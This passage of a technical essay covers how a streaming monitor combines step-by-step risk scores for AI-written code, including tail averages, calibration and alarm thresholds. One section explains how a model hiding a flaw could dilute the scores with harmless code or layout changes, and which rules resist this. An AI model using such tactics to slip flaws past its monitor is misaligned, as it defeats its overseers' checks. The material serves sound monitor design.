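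Length can also distort a comparison of rules. Yu and colleagues found two datasets in which vulnerable samples were up to three times as long as secure ones, and excluded both from training because a model could learn to classify samples by length. Such data would also make the maximum and the at-least-one formula look better than they are, because their scores tend to rise with length. A fair comparison needs vulnerable and secure samples of similar length.

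### Tail fraction, fixed count or window

The best guide to choosing between conditional value-at-risk and the mean is the share of steps in a flawed file that are flawed. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, calls this share the witness rate. According to the survey, representing a sample by its single most suspicious piece is appropriate when the sample contains only one such piece. At witness rates of 50% or more, methods that judge the sample as a whole generally did better.

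*Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* reports experiments on ten-second sound recordings that suggest the same conclusion. In one dataset, no event lasted longer than three seconds, and training with the maximum gave a better F1 score than training with the mean (0.742 against 0.543). In another, events typically filled at least four seconds and often the whole recording, and the mean did better (0.397 against 0.257). This evidence is indirect because the systems differed only in their training rule and all used the maximum when tested.

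SecCodePRM's dataset tables give the share of vulnerable steps in the vulnerable samples of four test sets. SVEN is a small, hand-checked collection, PrimeVul contains C and C++ functions paired with their repairs, and PreciseBugs and ReposVul contain much longer samples. The number of flawed steps below is approximate because it is the product of two averages. The last two columns show the verdict on a finished file with the listed share of flawed steps if those steps score 0.90 and the others 0.05.

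| Test set | Steps per flawed sample | Share flawed | Flawed steps | Mean | CVaR, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 14 | 22% | 3 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| PrimeVul | 20 | 19% | 4 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| PreciseBugs | 115 | 13% | 15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| ReposVul | 182 | 9% | 16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the mean would pass all four of these files and CVaR would flag them. This is a good argument for a tail fraction q of about 10%. The value of q should be no larger than the smallest share of flawed steps that the monitor must catch reliably. But averages hide the hardest cases, such as a 182-step file with one flawed step. Its share is 0.5% and its CVaR is 0.10, which is below the threshold.

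Yu and colleagues compared each vulnerable function with its repaired version and labelled every step that the repair changed as vulnerable. A repair that also renames a variable therefore raises the share of steps labelled vulnerable, even though the renamed lines were harmless. When the researchers knew which step caused the flaw, they also applied this label to the steps of every function that calls the flawed code. When they had no repaired version, they gave every step the label of the whole function, so the share for a vulnerable function is 100%.

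Which steps count as vulnerable can greatly affect the choice of q. If one step in 20 is flawed, the share is 5% and CVaR at 10% is 0.475. If three calling steps also count as vulnerable and score 0.90, the share rises to 20% and CVaR to 0.90. A local score should be high only where a flaw enters the code, but a scorer trained on the wider labels will also give the callers high scores. A team should therefore choose q by running its own scorer on files known to be flawed and counting the high scores, instead of taking q from a published dataset.

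A top-k mean suits flaws that produce about the same number of high scores in a short file as in a long one, and k should be no larger than that number. The four test sets don't exactly fit either a fixed count or a fixed share of flawed steps. ReposVul samples are 13 times as long as SVEN samples and have about five times as many flawed steps. The datasets also differ in language and labelling, so this is weak evidence about how the number of flawed steps grows with length.

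A simple compromise is to cap the tail, for example at 10% of the steps but never more than three. This rule matches CVaR for the first 30 steps and a top-3 mean afterwards. If one step scores 0.90 and the rest score 0.05, the verdict never falls below 0.333, however long the file is. But after 30 steps, false alarms grow with length again, as they do for the maximum.

A sliding window works best when the signs of a flaw are close together, such as three consecutive statements that build and run a database query. It works poorly when they are far apart, as with the file name read at step 4 and used at step 17. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on very long prompts, a probe with a ten-token window kept both false positives and false negatives low, while the plain mean missed almost every attack.

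### Where one step ends and the next begins

All these formulas depend on T, which depends on how the monitor divides the code. If file A's 19 harmless steps merge into nine, the finished file's mean rises from 0.0925 to 0.135 and its CVaR from 0.475 to 0.90. If each harmless step instead splits in two, the mean falls to 0.072 and the CVaR to 0.268. The program is the same in all three cases, and a few blank lines could cause the difference. The maximum stays at 0.90 as long as step 8 stays intact.

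Weighting each step by its length is one remedy, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition of CVaR allows it. Splitting a harmless step then has no effect if both halves keep its score, because their weights add up to the original weight. But dangerous code can be short, and length weighting then reduces its influence. If step 8 contains only 2% of file A's characters, the weighted mean is 0.067 and the weighted CVaR is 0.22, both lower than the unweighted values.

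Boundaries also affect the scores. If step 8 merges with harmless neighbours, the larger step is at least as likely to contain a flaw, so a perfect scorer would return at least 0.90. A real scorer may return less. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If a text's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its k sentences, and D is the average distance between pairs of sentences, the average distance from the text to its sentences is

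1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a block of two unrelated sentences (D = 1), the distance between the block's summary and each sentence is 0.29, and for ten it is 0.68. The more varied the contents of a block, the less its summary resembles any one part. This is a reason to test whether a scorer misses one bad line in a large step, although the theorem is not about risk scores.

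Splitting a dangerous step can lower the maximum score. Suppose step 8 becomes two steps, each with a 68.4% chance of a flaw given that everything before it is sound. The chance of at least one flaw is still 1 − 0.316², or 90%, but the maximum drops to 0.684. Step boundaries don't affect the at-least-one formula if the scores are calibrated in this way, but they affect it a lot if the scorer gives every harmless step 0.05. Splitting file C's 20 steps into 40 then raises the result from 64% to 87%.

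There is no agreed way to define a step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that cutting text at every line break can make a scorer penalise a valid step just because it was cut at an awkward place. To train SecCodePRM, Yu and colleagues removed comment-only steps and used the code's syntax to adjust the boundaries. They joined a closing statement such as "return 0;" to the step before it, but only if both had the same label. A monitor has no labels while the code is arriving, so it cannot reproduce these boundaries.

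A team should split code into steps the same way when training and running its scorer, preferably by syntax rather than layout. It can then test the whole monitor by reformatting a set of files without changing what they do. If many verdicts change, the monitor is partly measuring layout.

### When the writer gains from a quiet monitor

So far, length and layout have varied by accident. But a model trying to get a flaw past its monitor, or an attacker steering the model through text it reads, could control how much harmless code the file contains, where the blank lines fall and how far apart the suspicious steps are.

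The mean, CVaR, log-mean-exp and the exponentially weighted average all depend on the amount of harmless code. Windows and rules for consecutive high scores depend on how far apart the high scores are. The maximum depends on neither, but it does depend on how the evidence is divided among steps. Never withdrawing an alarm is a partial defence, because it prevents harmless code written after the flaw from cancelling the alarm, but harmless code written before the flaw can still lower the combined score.

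Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) analyse this problem for malicious software in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They call a detector robust if no change available to an attacker can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. They prove that a detector is robust if it uses only measurements that the attacker can increase but not reduce, and its score never falls when one of them rises. Conversely, every robust detector can be rewritten in this form. Proportions do not qualify, because an attacker who cannot remove something can still reduce its share by adding other things, and the mean and CVaR have the same weakness.

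In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built such a detector for Android apps. It converts each feature of an app, such as a permission, into a list of numbers, takes the maximum at each position across these lists, and combines the results using weights that cannot be negative. They tested five attack methods, including one that used full knowledge of the detector. Each could insert up to 100 pieces of harmless code, but none made the detector miss an app it had previously detected.

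This kind of robustness has a drawback. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose detection rate fell by about 13% because its score could only rise, so no feature could count as evidence that an input was harmless. For a code monitor, the equivalent problem is a score that stays high after the model has repaired the flaw.

The guarantee also assumes that the detector converts each feature separately, so adding a feature doesn't change the existing values. A code scorer that reads each step together with everything before it violates this assumption. Earlier text may lower the scores of later steps, which would also lower the maximum of those scores. A rule that resists dilution therefore protects only the aggregation, and the team needs a separate test of whether surrounding code can sway the scorer.

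To catch severe flaws, a monitor can use the maximum score alongside CVaR. Setting a higher threshold for the maximum limits false alarms, and a second scorer can check the alarms it raises. Removing comment-only steps and standardising the layout before scoring gives the model that writes the code less control over the number of steps, T.

The scorer must also process the whole output, because no aggregation rule can account for code that was never scored. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, they score one window from the start and another from the end, and take the higher score where the two overlap. The two windows cover about twice the training length, so anything longer needs more windows.

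## Calibrating the step scores

The rules so far have mostly assumed calibrated scores. If only 40% of the steps that receive a score of 0.90 are flawed, that score deserves much less attention, and the scores need recalibrating. Setting the alarm threshold is separate from recalibration and can work without calibrated scores. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only past cases that are statistically interchangeable with future ones.

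### Average error and the rare high scores

A reliability diagram shows calibration by sorting steps into score bands and plotting each band's average score against the share of its steps that are flawed. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a band's average score and its share of flawed steps, weighted by the number of steps in each band.

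That weighting hides errors in the tail. Suppose a scorer has rated 10,000 steps. In the lowest band, 9,900 steps score 0.01 on average and 99 are flawed, so the average score matches the flaw rate exactly. In the highest band, 100 steps score 0.95 on average and 40 are flawed, a gap of 0.55. The ECE is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055, which looks excellent. But in a 20-step file with one of those 100 steps, CVaR at q = 10% averages the two highest scores, so the verdict is too high by about 0.275, or 50 times the ECE. The mean is too high by 0.0275 and the maximum by 0.55.

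One alternative is to give every band the same weight, which yields 0.275 here. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports this figure alongside the ECE and a "positive" Brier score, which penalises a process reward model only for overestimating the chance of success. For a monitor, overestimating success is the dangerous error because it understates the risk.

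The two averages can diverge widely on mathematics problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared a process reward model's scores with how often continuations of each partial solution reached the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models writing the solutions, succeeded in only 2.7% of attempts on AIME competition problems, so success was rare, as flaws are in code. After recalibration, the ECE was 0.078, but the error was 0.399 when the bands were weighted equally.

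A useless score can also have a low ECE. If 1% of steps are flawed, a scorer that always returns 0.01 has an ECE of zero. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) contains a milder case. One of its confidence measures was the share of 20 programs for the same task that passed the security tests. The ECE of this measure was almost zero by construction, but all 20 programs had the same score, so it could not distinguish the insecure ones from the rest.

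### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Three standard methods correct scores after training, using labelled code that was not used to train the scorer. Two of them work on the log-odds of the score s, L = ln[s / (1 − s)], which are zero at s = 0.50 and have no upper or lower limit.

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number: L′ = L / T.
- Platt scaling fits a slope and a shift: L′ = aL + b.
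- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, choosing the heights that minimise the squared error against the labels.

**Temperature scaling** suits a scorer whose scores are too close to 0 and 1. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.75, but a score of 0.05 rises to 0.19. When flaws are rare, 0.05 is probably already too high, so scaling makes the error worse. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted a separate temperature to each of six general language models that judged whether content was harmful. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. However, half of Hu's test items were harmful, so the same temperatures would not suit a codebase where one step in 100 is flawed.

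Platt scaling can lower all the scores through its shift b. Suppose a scorer is calibrated on data in which half the steps are flawed, but in practice only 1% are. The odds of a flaw must fall by a factor of 99, so a = 1 and b = −ln 99 ≈ −4.6. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.083. This assumes that flawed steps look the same in both settings, and that clean steps do too.

**Isotonic regression** makes no assumption about the curve's shape. It fits a staircase, and the height of each stair depends on the cases that fall on it. If the three highest-scoring steps in the calibration data are all flawed, it assigns a probability of 1.00 to every future step that scores as high. But all three would be flawed about one time in 20 even if the true rate were 37%. Isotonic regression also assigns the same probability to different scores that fall on the same stair.

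To measure a flaw rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 92 labelled steps from the high-scoring tail. If one step in 200 scores that high, a random sample would have to contain about 18,400 steps to include that many. The team would need far fewer labels if it labelled all the high-scoring steps and a small random share of the rest, then weighted the two groups to correct for the uneven sampling.

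Temperature and Platt scaling need fewer high scores because they fit one curve to all the data. But the many low scores mostly determine that curve, so it may be wrong for high scores. A sensible default is Platt scaling plus a separate check of the highest scores, with isotonic regression reserved for teams that have hundreds of labelled high-scoring steps.

A calibration curve cannot restore information that the scores have lost. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that only outputs a label with one that reasons first. Rescaling with a single temperature cut the label-only guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and with false positives limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. With scores like these, CVaR only counts the ones in the tail.

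A single curve also gives every step with the same score the same correction. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a simpler band-by-band correction typically failed on AIME, which was harder than the problems used for calibration. They instead retrained the model's output layer to predict quantiles of the success rate, taking into account the problem and the step's position. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, improved on this only for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably, using a method that guarantees the predicted quantiles are in the right order.

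### How the scale changes the ranking of files

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, never change which of two steps has the higher score, but they can change which of two files has the higher CVaR. Suppose the two worst steps of one 20-step file score 0.99 and 0.05, and those of another score 0.60 and 0.55. CVaR over the worst 10% of steps is the mean of these two scores, which is 0.52 for the first file and 0.575 for the second. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 reverses the order, giving about 0.548 for the first file and 0.538 for the second.

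| Scale | Worst pair 0.99, 0.05 | Worst pair 0.60, 0.55 | Riskier file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.52 | 0.575 | Second |
| Average after temperature scaling, T = 2 | 0.548 | 0.538 | First |
| Average of log-odds | 0.83 | 0.30 | First |
| Maximum, on any of these scales | 0.99 before scaling | 0.60 before scaling | First |

Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability range. The gap between 0.98 and 0.99 becomes larger than the gap between 0.60 and 0.65, so a near-certain flaw counts for more. This can change the rankings produced by CVaR, the mean, the top-k mean, sliding windows and every other rule that adds or averages scores. The maximum, VaR and the rule for consecutive high scores each return one of the existing scores, so a strictly increasing change of scale does not change their rankings. Only the alarm threshold has to be converted to the new scale.

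The right scale depends on the target:

| Target | Scale | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed steps, in the file or its tail | Probability | Average |
| Expected damage | Probability × damage | Add |
| Chance of at least one flaw, with independent steps | −ln(1 − s) | Add |
| Evidence that a whole script is malicious | Log-odds | Add each sign's shift to the starting value |
| Risk of the worst step | Any | Maximum |

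CVaR over local scores should average probabilities, because the result is then the expected share of flawed steps in the tail. An average of log-odds doesn't have this meaning, but it can still be useful when several scores are noisy readings of the same risk, since on the probability scale a score near 0.99 can err much further down than up. However, a few extreme values can dominate an average of log-odds. A score of 0.9999 has about twice the log-odds of 0.99, and a score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so a program must cap the scores before averaging them.

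SecCodePRM's safety margin is a linearly rescaled and reversed probability, so converting it to a risk score does not change how the mean or CVaR ranks files.

### Selecting the worst scores also selects errors

Suppose every step in a 200-step file has a true risk of 0.20 and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors cancel in the mean, but the worst 10% of the scores come mostly from steps with large positive errors. The table shows how far each verdict on a finished file exceeds 0.20 on average.

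| Rule | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, q = 10% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Maximum | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

CVaR's inflation hardly changes with length, so a slightly higher alarm threshold can offset it. The maximum's inflation keeps growing with length, which is another reason it produces more false alarms in long files. Checking the verdict after every step further inflates the scores from all three rules, even the mean, because the monitor then acts on the highest of many noisy verdicts.

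The effect is strongest when the true risks are close together. In file A, step 8 will score highest despite small errors in the other steps' scores, and its own error is as likely to be negative as positive. Noise therefore raises the combined scores of uneventful files more than those of files with one obvious danger, which narrows the gap between them that CVaR is supposed to reveal.

If half the variance of the error is shared by every step in a file, CVaR's inflation after 200 steps drops from 0.09 to about 0.06. But averaging doesn't cancel the shared part, so the mean is now typically off by about 0.035 in any given file.

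Recalibration can remove the inflation, because a scorer whose errors average zero can still be miscalibrated. Every step in the example has a true risk of 0.20, so 20% of the steps that score 0.34 are flawed, the same as at any other score, and a correct calibration curve would map every score to 0.20. If the true risks instead varied around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the right correction would halve each score's distance from 0.20, so 0.34 would become 0.27.

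A calibration curve fitted to all files together is right only on average. It overstates the worst scores in a uniformly safe file and understates those in a dangerous one. A second scorer can provide a more direct check by rating the steps that the first one selected. If the two scorers' errors are independent, the second set of scores has no selection bias, and the difference between the two averages shows how much of the first average was noise.

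### Why scores for code go wrong

**Training that overweights flaws.** Flawed steps are rare, and a scorer that calls everything safe makes few mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that in some datasets less than 1% of all steps were vulnerable, so they gave the vulnerable class extra weight in training. If each flawed step counts w times, the score that minimises the training loss is

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

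where p is the true probability. The odds are w times too high. With w = 99, a step with a 1% risk gets a score of 0.50, and a score of 0.90 means a risk of 8.3%. Platt scaling with b = −ln w undoes this exactly if training reached the minimum. The weighting does no harm to a rule that uses only the order of the steps, but it distorts the mean and CVaR.

A related problem is that balanced test sets overstate how often alarms are correct when vulnerable code is rare. *ObliVul* (2026) tested a vulnerability detector on 422 C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. The detector flagged 87.4% of the vulnerable functions and 40.3% of the repaired ones, so 68% of its alarms were correct. If one function in 100 were vulnerable and both rates stayed the same, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

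A scorer trained on a static analyser's output learns to predict what the analyser would flag. Suppose the analyser is as accurate as Code Shield, which catches 79% of insecure code and is correct in 96% of its alarms. It then produces about 82 labels for every 100 real flaws (0.79 / 0.96). A scorer that matches those labels perfectly understates the risk by 18% on average, and by 100% for types of flaw that the analyser cannot detect. Recalibrating with labels from the same analyser would not reveal the error.

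**Short prefixes.** The first few lines of a file give little evidence of whether it is flawed, so a prefix score should usually stay near the overall rate of flawed files. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) showed chat prompts to guard models 10% at a time. Existing guards' risk scores often jumped from low to near certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" elsewhere in the prompt reversed the verdict. A code scorer's risk score may also jump at a line that reads a password, even if the next line hashes it.

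**New languages and larger projects.** Siddiq and colleagues asked three code-writing models how confident they were that their own code was secure. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.41 on self-contained Python tasks, and between 0.70 and 0.73 on tasks in real projects. On the project tasks, GPT-4o-mini's ECE ranged from 0.59 for PHP to 0.77 for Python. The comparison exaggerates the effect of project size, because the project tasks were repairs rather than new code, and the researchers counted any repair that failed the ordinary tests as insecure. A separate monitor might also do better than a model judging its own work.

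A scorer can be well calibrated for one code-writing model's output and badly calibrated for another's. In Park and colleagues' test on the MATH500 problems, one reward model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098 on solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.279 on those by the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B. On AIME, the ECE was lowest on the weak model's solutions, at 0.236, and highest on those by R1-Qwen-7B, a stronger reasoning model, at 0.508. So a team cannot assume that calibration will improve when it switches to a better code-writing model. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) also found guard models miscalibrated when the model writing the responses changed.

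### Recent measurements

Most published measurements concern mathematics, chat or whole functions. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compares 13 ways of measuring a model's confidence in vulnerability detection, using seven code models trained on C functions from the Devign dataset and tested on 2,732 more. Hu's benchmark contains about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. Lek and colleagues compared existing guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard, which tests whether a text is easier to reconstruct under the label "safe" or "unsafe". The ranges in the table cover different models or confidence measures. The rows are not directly comparable because the data and the share of harmful cases differ.

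| Scorer and test | ECE before | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model, MATH500 (Park and colleagues) | 0.098–0.279 | 0.086–0.152 |
| Process reward model, AIME (Park and colleagues) | 0.236–0.508 | 0.004–0.098 |
| General language models as moderators (Hu) | 0.126–0.368 | 2.8 to 6.0 times lower |
| Qwen3Guard (Lek and colleagues) | 0.138 | Not tested |
| LLaDA-Guard (Lek and colleagues) | 0.088 | Not tested |
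| Vulnerability detectors (Rathnasuriya and Yang) | 0.018–0.487 | Often 0.004–0.086 with Platt scaling |

The low figures after recalibration are less reassuring than they look. With equally weighted bands, errors on AIME still ranged from 0.126 to 0.399. For Qwen-2.5-7B's solutions on MATH500, recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.098 to 0.086 but raised the equally weighted error from 0.098 to 0.123.

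Nor did better calibration make the vulnerability detectors better at finding flaws. They classified only 60% to 64% of functions correctly, on a dataset in which 54% are vulnerable. For one of them, CodeBERT, isotonic regression cut the ECE of one confidence measure from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the measure was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. (Temperature scaling raised another measure's ECE from 14.6% to 20.3%. Rathnasuriya and Yang applied the temperature to the confidence measure itself, so this is weak evidence against the standard method, which uses log-odds.)

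Hu's results also show that a model with a low ECE can miss much of the harmful content. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed the most harmful content (54%). Llama-3.1-8B had an overall ECE of 0.368, but its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of the benign items with high confidence. Even a calibrated scorer shows some error when items are split by their true label, but not such a large difference between the two groups. Dedicated guard models had a lower average ECE than general models (0.13 against 0.205), although two of the four missed more than a third of the harmful items.

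Yu and colleagues evaluated SecCodePRM by accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score, none of which measures calibration. A team that wants to average scores from SecCodePRM or a similar model should therefore measure calibration on its own code.

### Checking by length, language and score band

Scores that are calibrated on average can still have opposite errors in different groups, such as being too high for Python and too low for C. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. For a code monitor, the natural groupings are by prefix length, programming language and score band.

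1. Collect finished outputs from the code-writing model now in use and divide them into steps exactly as the monitor does. Leave out any code that the scorer saw in training.
2. Label every step that scores 0.50 or more and a random 2% of the others, counting each of those 50 times. Use expert reviewers or working exploits instead of the analyser that supplied the training labels. For a local score, the label records whether the step introduced a flaw. For a prefix score, it records whether the finished output was flawed. If the scorer predicts failure within a fixed number of steps, as Huang and colleagues' monitor can, the label must use the same limit.
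3. Sort the steps by prefix length (1–10, 11–50 and over 50 steps), language and score band (below 0.01, 0.01–0.10, 0.10–0.50, 0.50–0.80 and above 0.80). Compare each group's average score with its share of flawed steps. If 50 steps average 0.90 and 30 of them are flawed, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 46% to 72%, so the scores are too high. In the lowest band, it takes about 600 clean steps in a row to show that the rate is below 0.5%.
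4. Widen the intervals to allow for clustering, since ten flawed steps from one file are weaker evidence than ten from different files. Resampling whole files instead of single steps does this. With four languages there are 60 groups, and about three will fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, so look for errors that recur in neighbouring groups. Merge groups that have too few steps.
5. Fit one correction for all the code, and add a separate shift b for a language or length only where the data clearly call for it. Test the result on fresh files, then recompute the files' verdicts, because the mean and CVaR may now rank them differently. Repeat the check whenever the scorer or the code-writing model changes.

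## Setting the alarm threshold

Even with calibrated scores and a suitable aggregation rule, a team has to choose the verdict score at which the monitor interrupts. The right threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, and on how high flawless outputs score while the model is writing them.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Suppose the verdict score p is a calibrated probability that the output is flawed. A false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. An alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM, so an alarm is the cheaper choice when

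p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a false alarm takes 10 minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss takes 490 minutes to fix, the threshold is 10/(10 + 490), or 0.02.

The formula assumes that the monitor must decide now. The prefix score of 0.30, for example, will move to 0.10 with probability 0.75 and to 0.90 with probability 0.25. If M is four times F, the threshold is 0.20, and an immediate alarm has an expected loss of 0.70F. If nothing runs until the file is complete, the monitor can wait one step and raise an alarm only if the score reaches 0.90. This reduces the expected loss to 0.25 × 0.10F + 0.75 × 0.10 × 4F = 0.325F.

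Most verdict scores are not probabilities that the output is flawed. CVaR over local scores, for example, estimates a share of steps. A team using such a score can compare thresholds by their total cost on labelled outputs, as the table does for 1,000 outputs, ten of them flawed.

| Threshold | Flawed outputs caught | False-alarm rate | Total cost if M = 100F | Total cost if M = 300F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
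| High | 70% | 0.5% | 305F | 905F |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 120F | 320F |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 149F | 249F |

The middle threshold is best when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the low threshold is best when a miss is 300 times as bad.

Even at the middle threshold, most alarms are false. Among 10,000 outputs, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 flawed ones but also flags 198 of the 9,900 flawless ones, so only 31% of its alarms are correct. Catching every flawed output would raise that figure to just 34%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 48%. When flaws are rare, it therefore makes sense to set a limit on false alarms first and then see how many flaws the monitor can catch within it.

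### Setting the threshold on peaks

A streaming monitor raises an alarm if the verdict score reaches the threshold at any step, so an output's peak score determines whether it triggers an alarm. The final score can be much lower. Suppose a flawless 20-step file is mistakenly scored 0.90 at step 3 and gets 0.05 at every other step. Its running mean falls from 0.333 at step 3 to 0.0925 at the end. A team that used the mean scores of finished files to choose a threshold of 0.15 would count this file as safe, but the monitor would stop it at step 3. Only rules whose verdict score never falls, such as the maximum and the at-least-one formula, always have the same peak and final score.

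The guard model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reread each chat answer after every sentence and stopped it once the probability of harm reached 0.5. This interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically after 7% of the text, but also 28.5% of harmless answers. A threshold of 0.5 may be reasonable for judging a complete answer once, but it is too low for repeated checks.

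To set a threshold on peaks:

1. Freeze the code-writing model, the division into steps, the scorer, its calibration curve and the aggregation rule. A change to any of them changes the peaks.
2. Collect outputs from normal use that played no part in training or calibrating the scorer, and take only one per task, because ten attempts at the same task are not ten independent cases. Have reviewers label them, and set aside the flawless ones.
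3. Run the whole monitor on each flawless output, step by step and with the alarm switched off. Record the peak.
4. Sort the peaks and choose a threshold that only the permitted share of them reaches, with the correction for sample size described below.
5. Run the monitor at this threshold on separate flawed outputs to measure the miss rate and how often the alarm comes in time. If it misses too many, the team needs a better scorer or aggregation rule, or must accept more false alarms.

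Labelling errors matter most in the outputs with the highest peaks. If reviewers overlook the flaws in 1% of the outputs they call flawless, a sample of 299 such outputs contains about three flawed ones. These probably have some of the highest peaks, and a threshold set above them will miss similar flaws. Reviewers should recheck the outputs with the highest peaks before anyone sets the threshold.

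### Guarantees from a limited sample

A threshold that 1% of the sampled peaks reach may have a true false-alarm rate well above 1%. Conformal risk control corrects for this without any assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For a limit α on the false-alarm rate and n flawless outputs, it works as follows:

1. Let k be the whole part of α(n + 1).
2. Set the threshold just above the k-th highest peak, so that at most k − 1 of the n outputs raise an alarm.
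3. The next flawless output can raise an alarm only if its peak is among the k highest of all n + 1. If the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the chance of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

Cheung and colleagues use the same ranking argument to limit the chance that an accepted stretch of mathematical reasoning contains an error. For a 1% limit, k is at least 1 only if there are at least 99 outputs. With exactly 99, the threshold must be above every peak. With 999, k is 10, so nine outputs may raise an alarm.

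This guarantee holds on average over all the samples a team might draw, so a threshold set from any one sample can have a higher false-alarm rate. If 100 teams each set a threshold just above the highest of their own 99 peaks, about 37 of them will have an actual false-alarm rate above 1%, and about 14 will have one above 2%.

High-probability methods give a stronger guarantee. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were above 1%, the chance that none of n flawless outputs raised an alarm would be less than 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A team that sets its threshold just above the highest peak score among 299 flawless outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 1%. If one of the outputs raises an alarm, the team needs 473 outputs for the same confidence.

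| Limit on false alarms | Guarantee on average | 95% confidence, no alarms in the sample | 95% confidence, one alarm in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 outputs | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These are minimum sizes. With the smallest sample, a single unusual file determines the threshold, so a larger sample usually allows a lower threshold, which catches more flaws.

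In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied a high-probability method to an AI agent that operates a desktop computer. Their verdict score is a running total of warning signs. The monitor subtracts a fixed amount from it at every step but never lets it fall below zero. They tested thresholds from high to low on successful runs and stopped at the first one for which a binomial test could not rule out a false-alarm rate above the chosen limit. With a 10% limit, the monitor flagged 6.6% of the 290 successful runs and 42.3% of the 71 failed ones, a median of 31 steps before the end. When they repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the data, the false-alarm rate on unseen runs exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% the method allows.

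The guarantee did not hold when a stronger model was used for planning, and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled. A team that upgrades its code-writing model therefore needs a new set of peaks.

Tied scores can also prevent a monitor from raising any alarms. Huang and colleagues tested 48 versions of their agent monitor with coarse scores and a 10% limit, and 25 raised no alarms on any test run. So many successful runs had reached the highest possible score that the threshold had to be above it. The researchers' first program also compared scores at too low a precision, which rounded some thresholds down to the tied score they were meant to exceed and produced extra false alarms.

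### One threshold against sequential tests

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor needs anything more complicated than one fixed threshold. They set the threshold with conformal risk control or with a high-probability bound, and counted a false alarm if any step of a safe output crossed it.

They compared this with two versions of *E-valuator* (2025), which treats monitoring as a sequential test. At every step, a classifier estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be for a failed output than for a successful one. The first version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. If the ratio is exact, then for a successful output its expected value is 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the output is. The second version sets its threshold from the highest ratios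 in held-out successful outputs, which is the peak procedure applied to a different score.

In the main test, a process reward model scored solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, wrote one set of solutions, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%, wrote the other. All the methods kept false alarms within the limit except the first version of the sequential test, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The sequential tests caught more of the wrong solutions than the fixed thresholds did, but much later. The fixed thresholds flagged the wrong solutions they caught about halfway through, on average.

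On harmful chat responses, the fixed thresholds again fired earlier. They caught the largest number of unsafe outputs on the FineHarm dataset, while the second sequential test caught the most on the other dataset, Anthropic's Red Teaming data.

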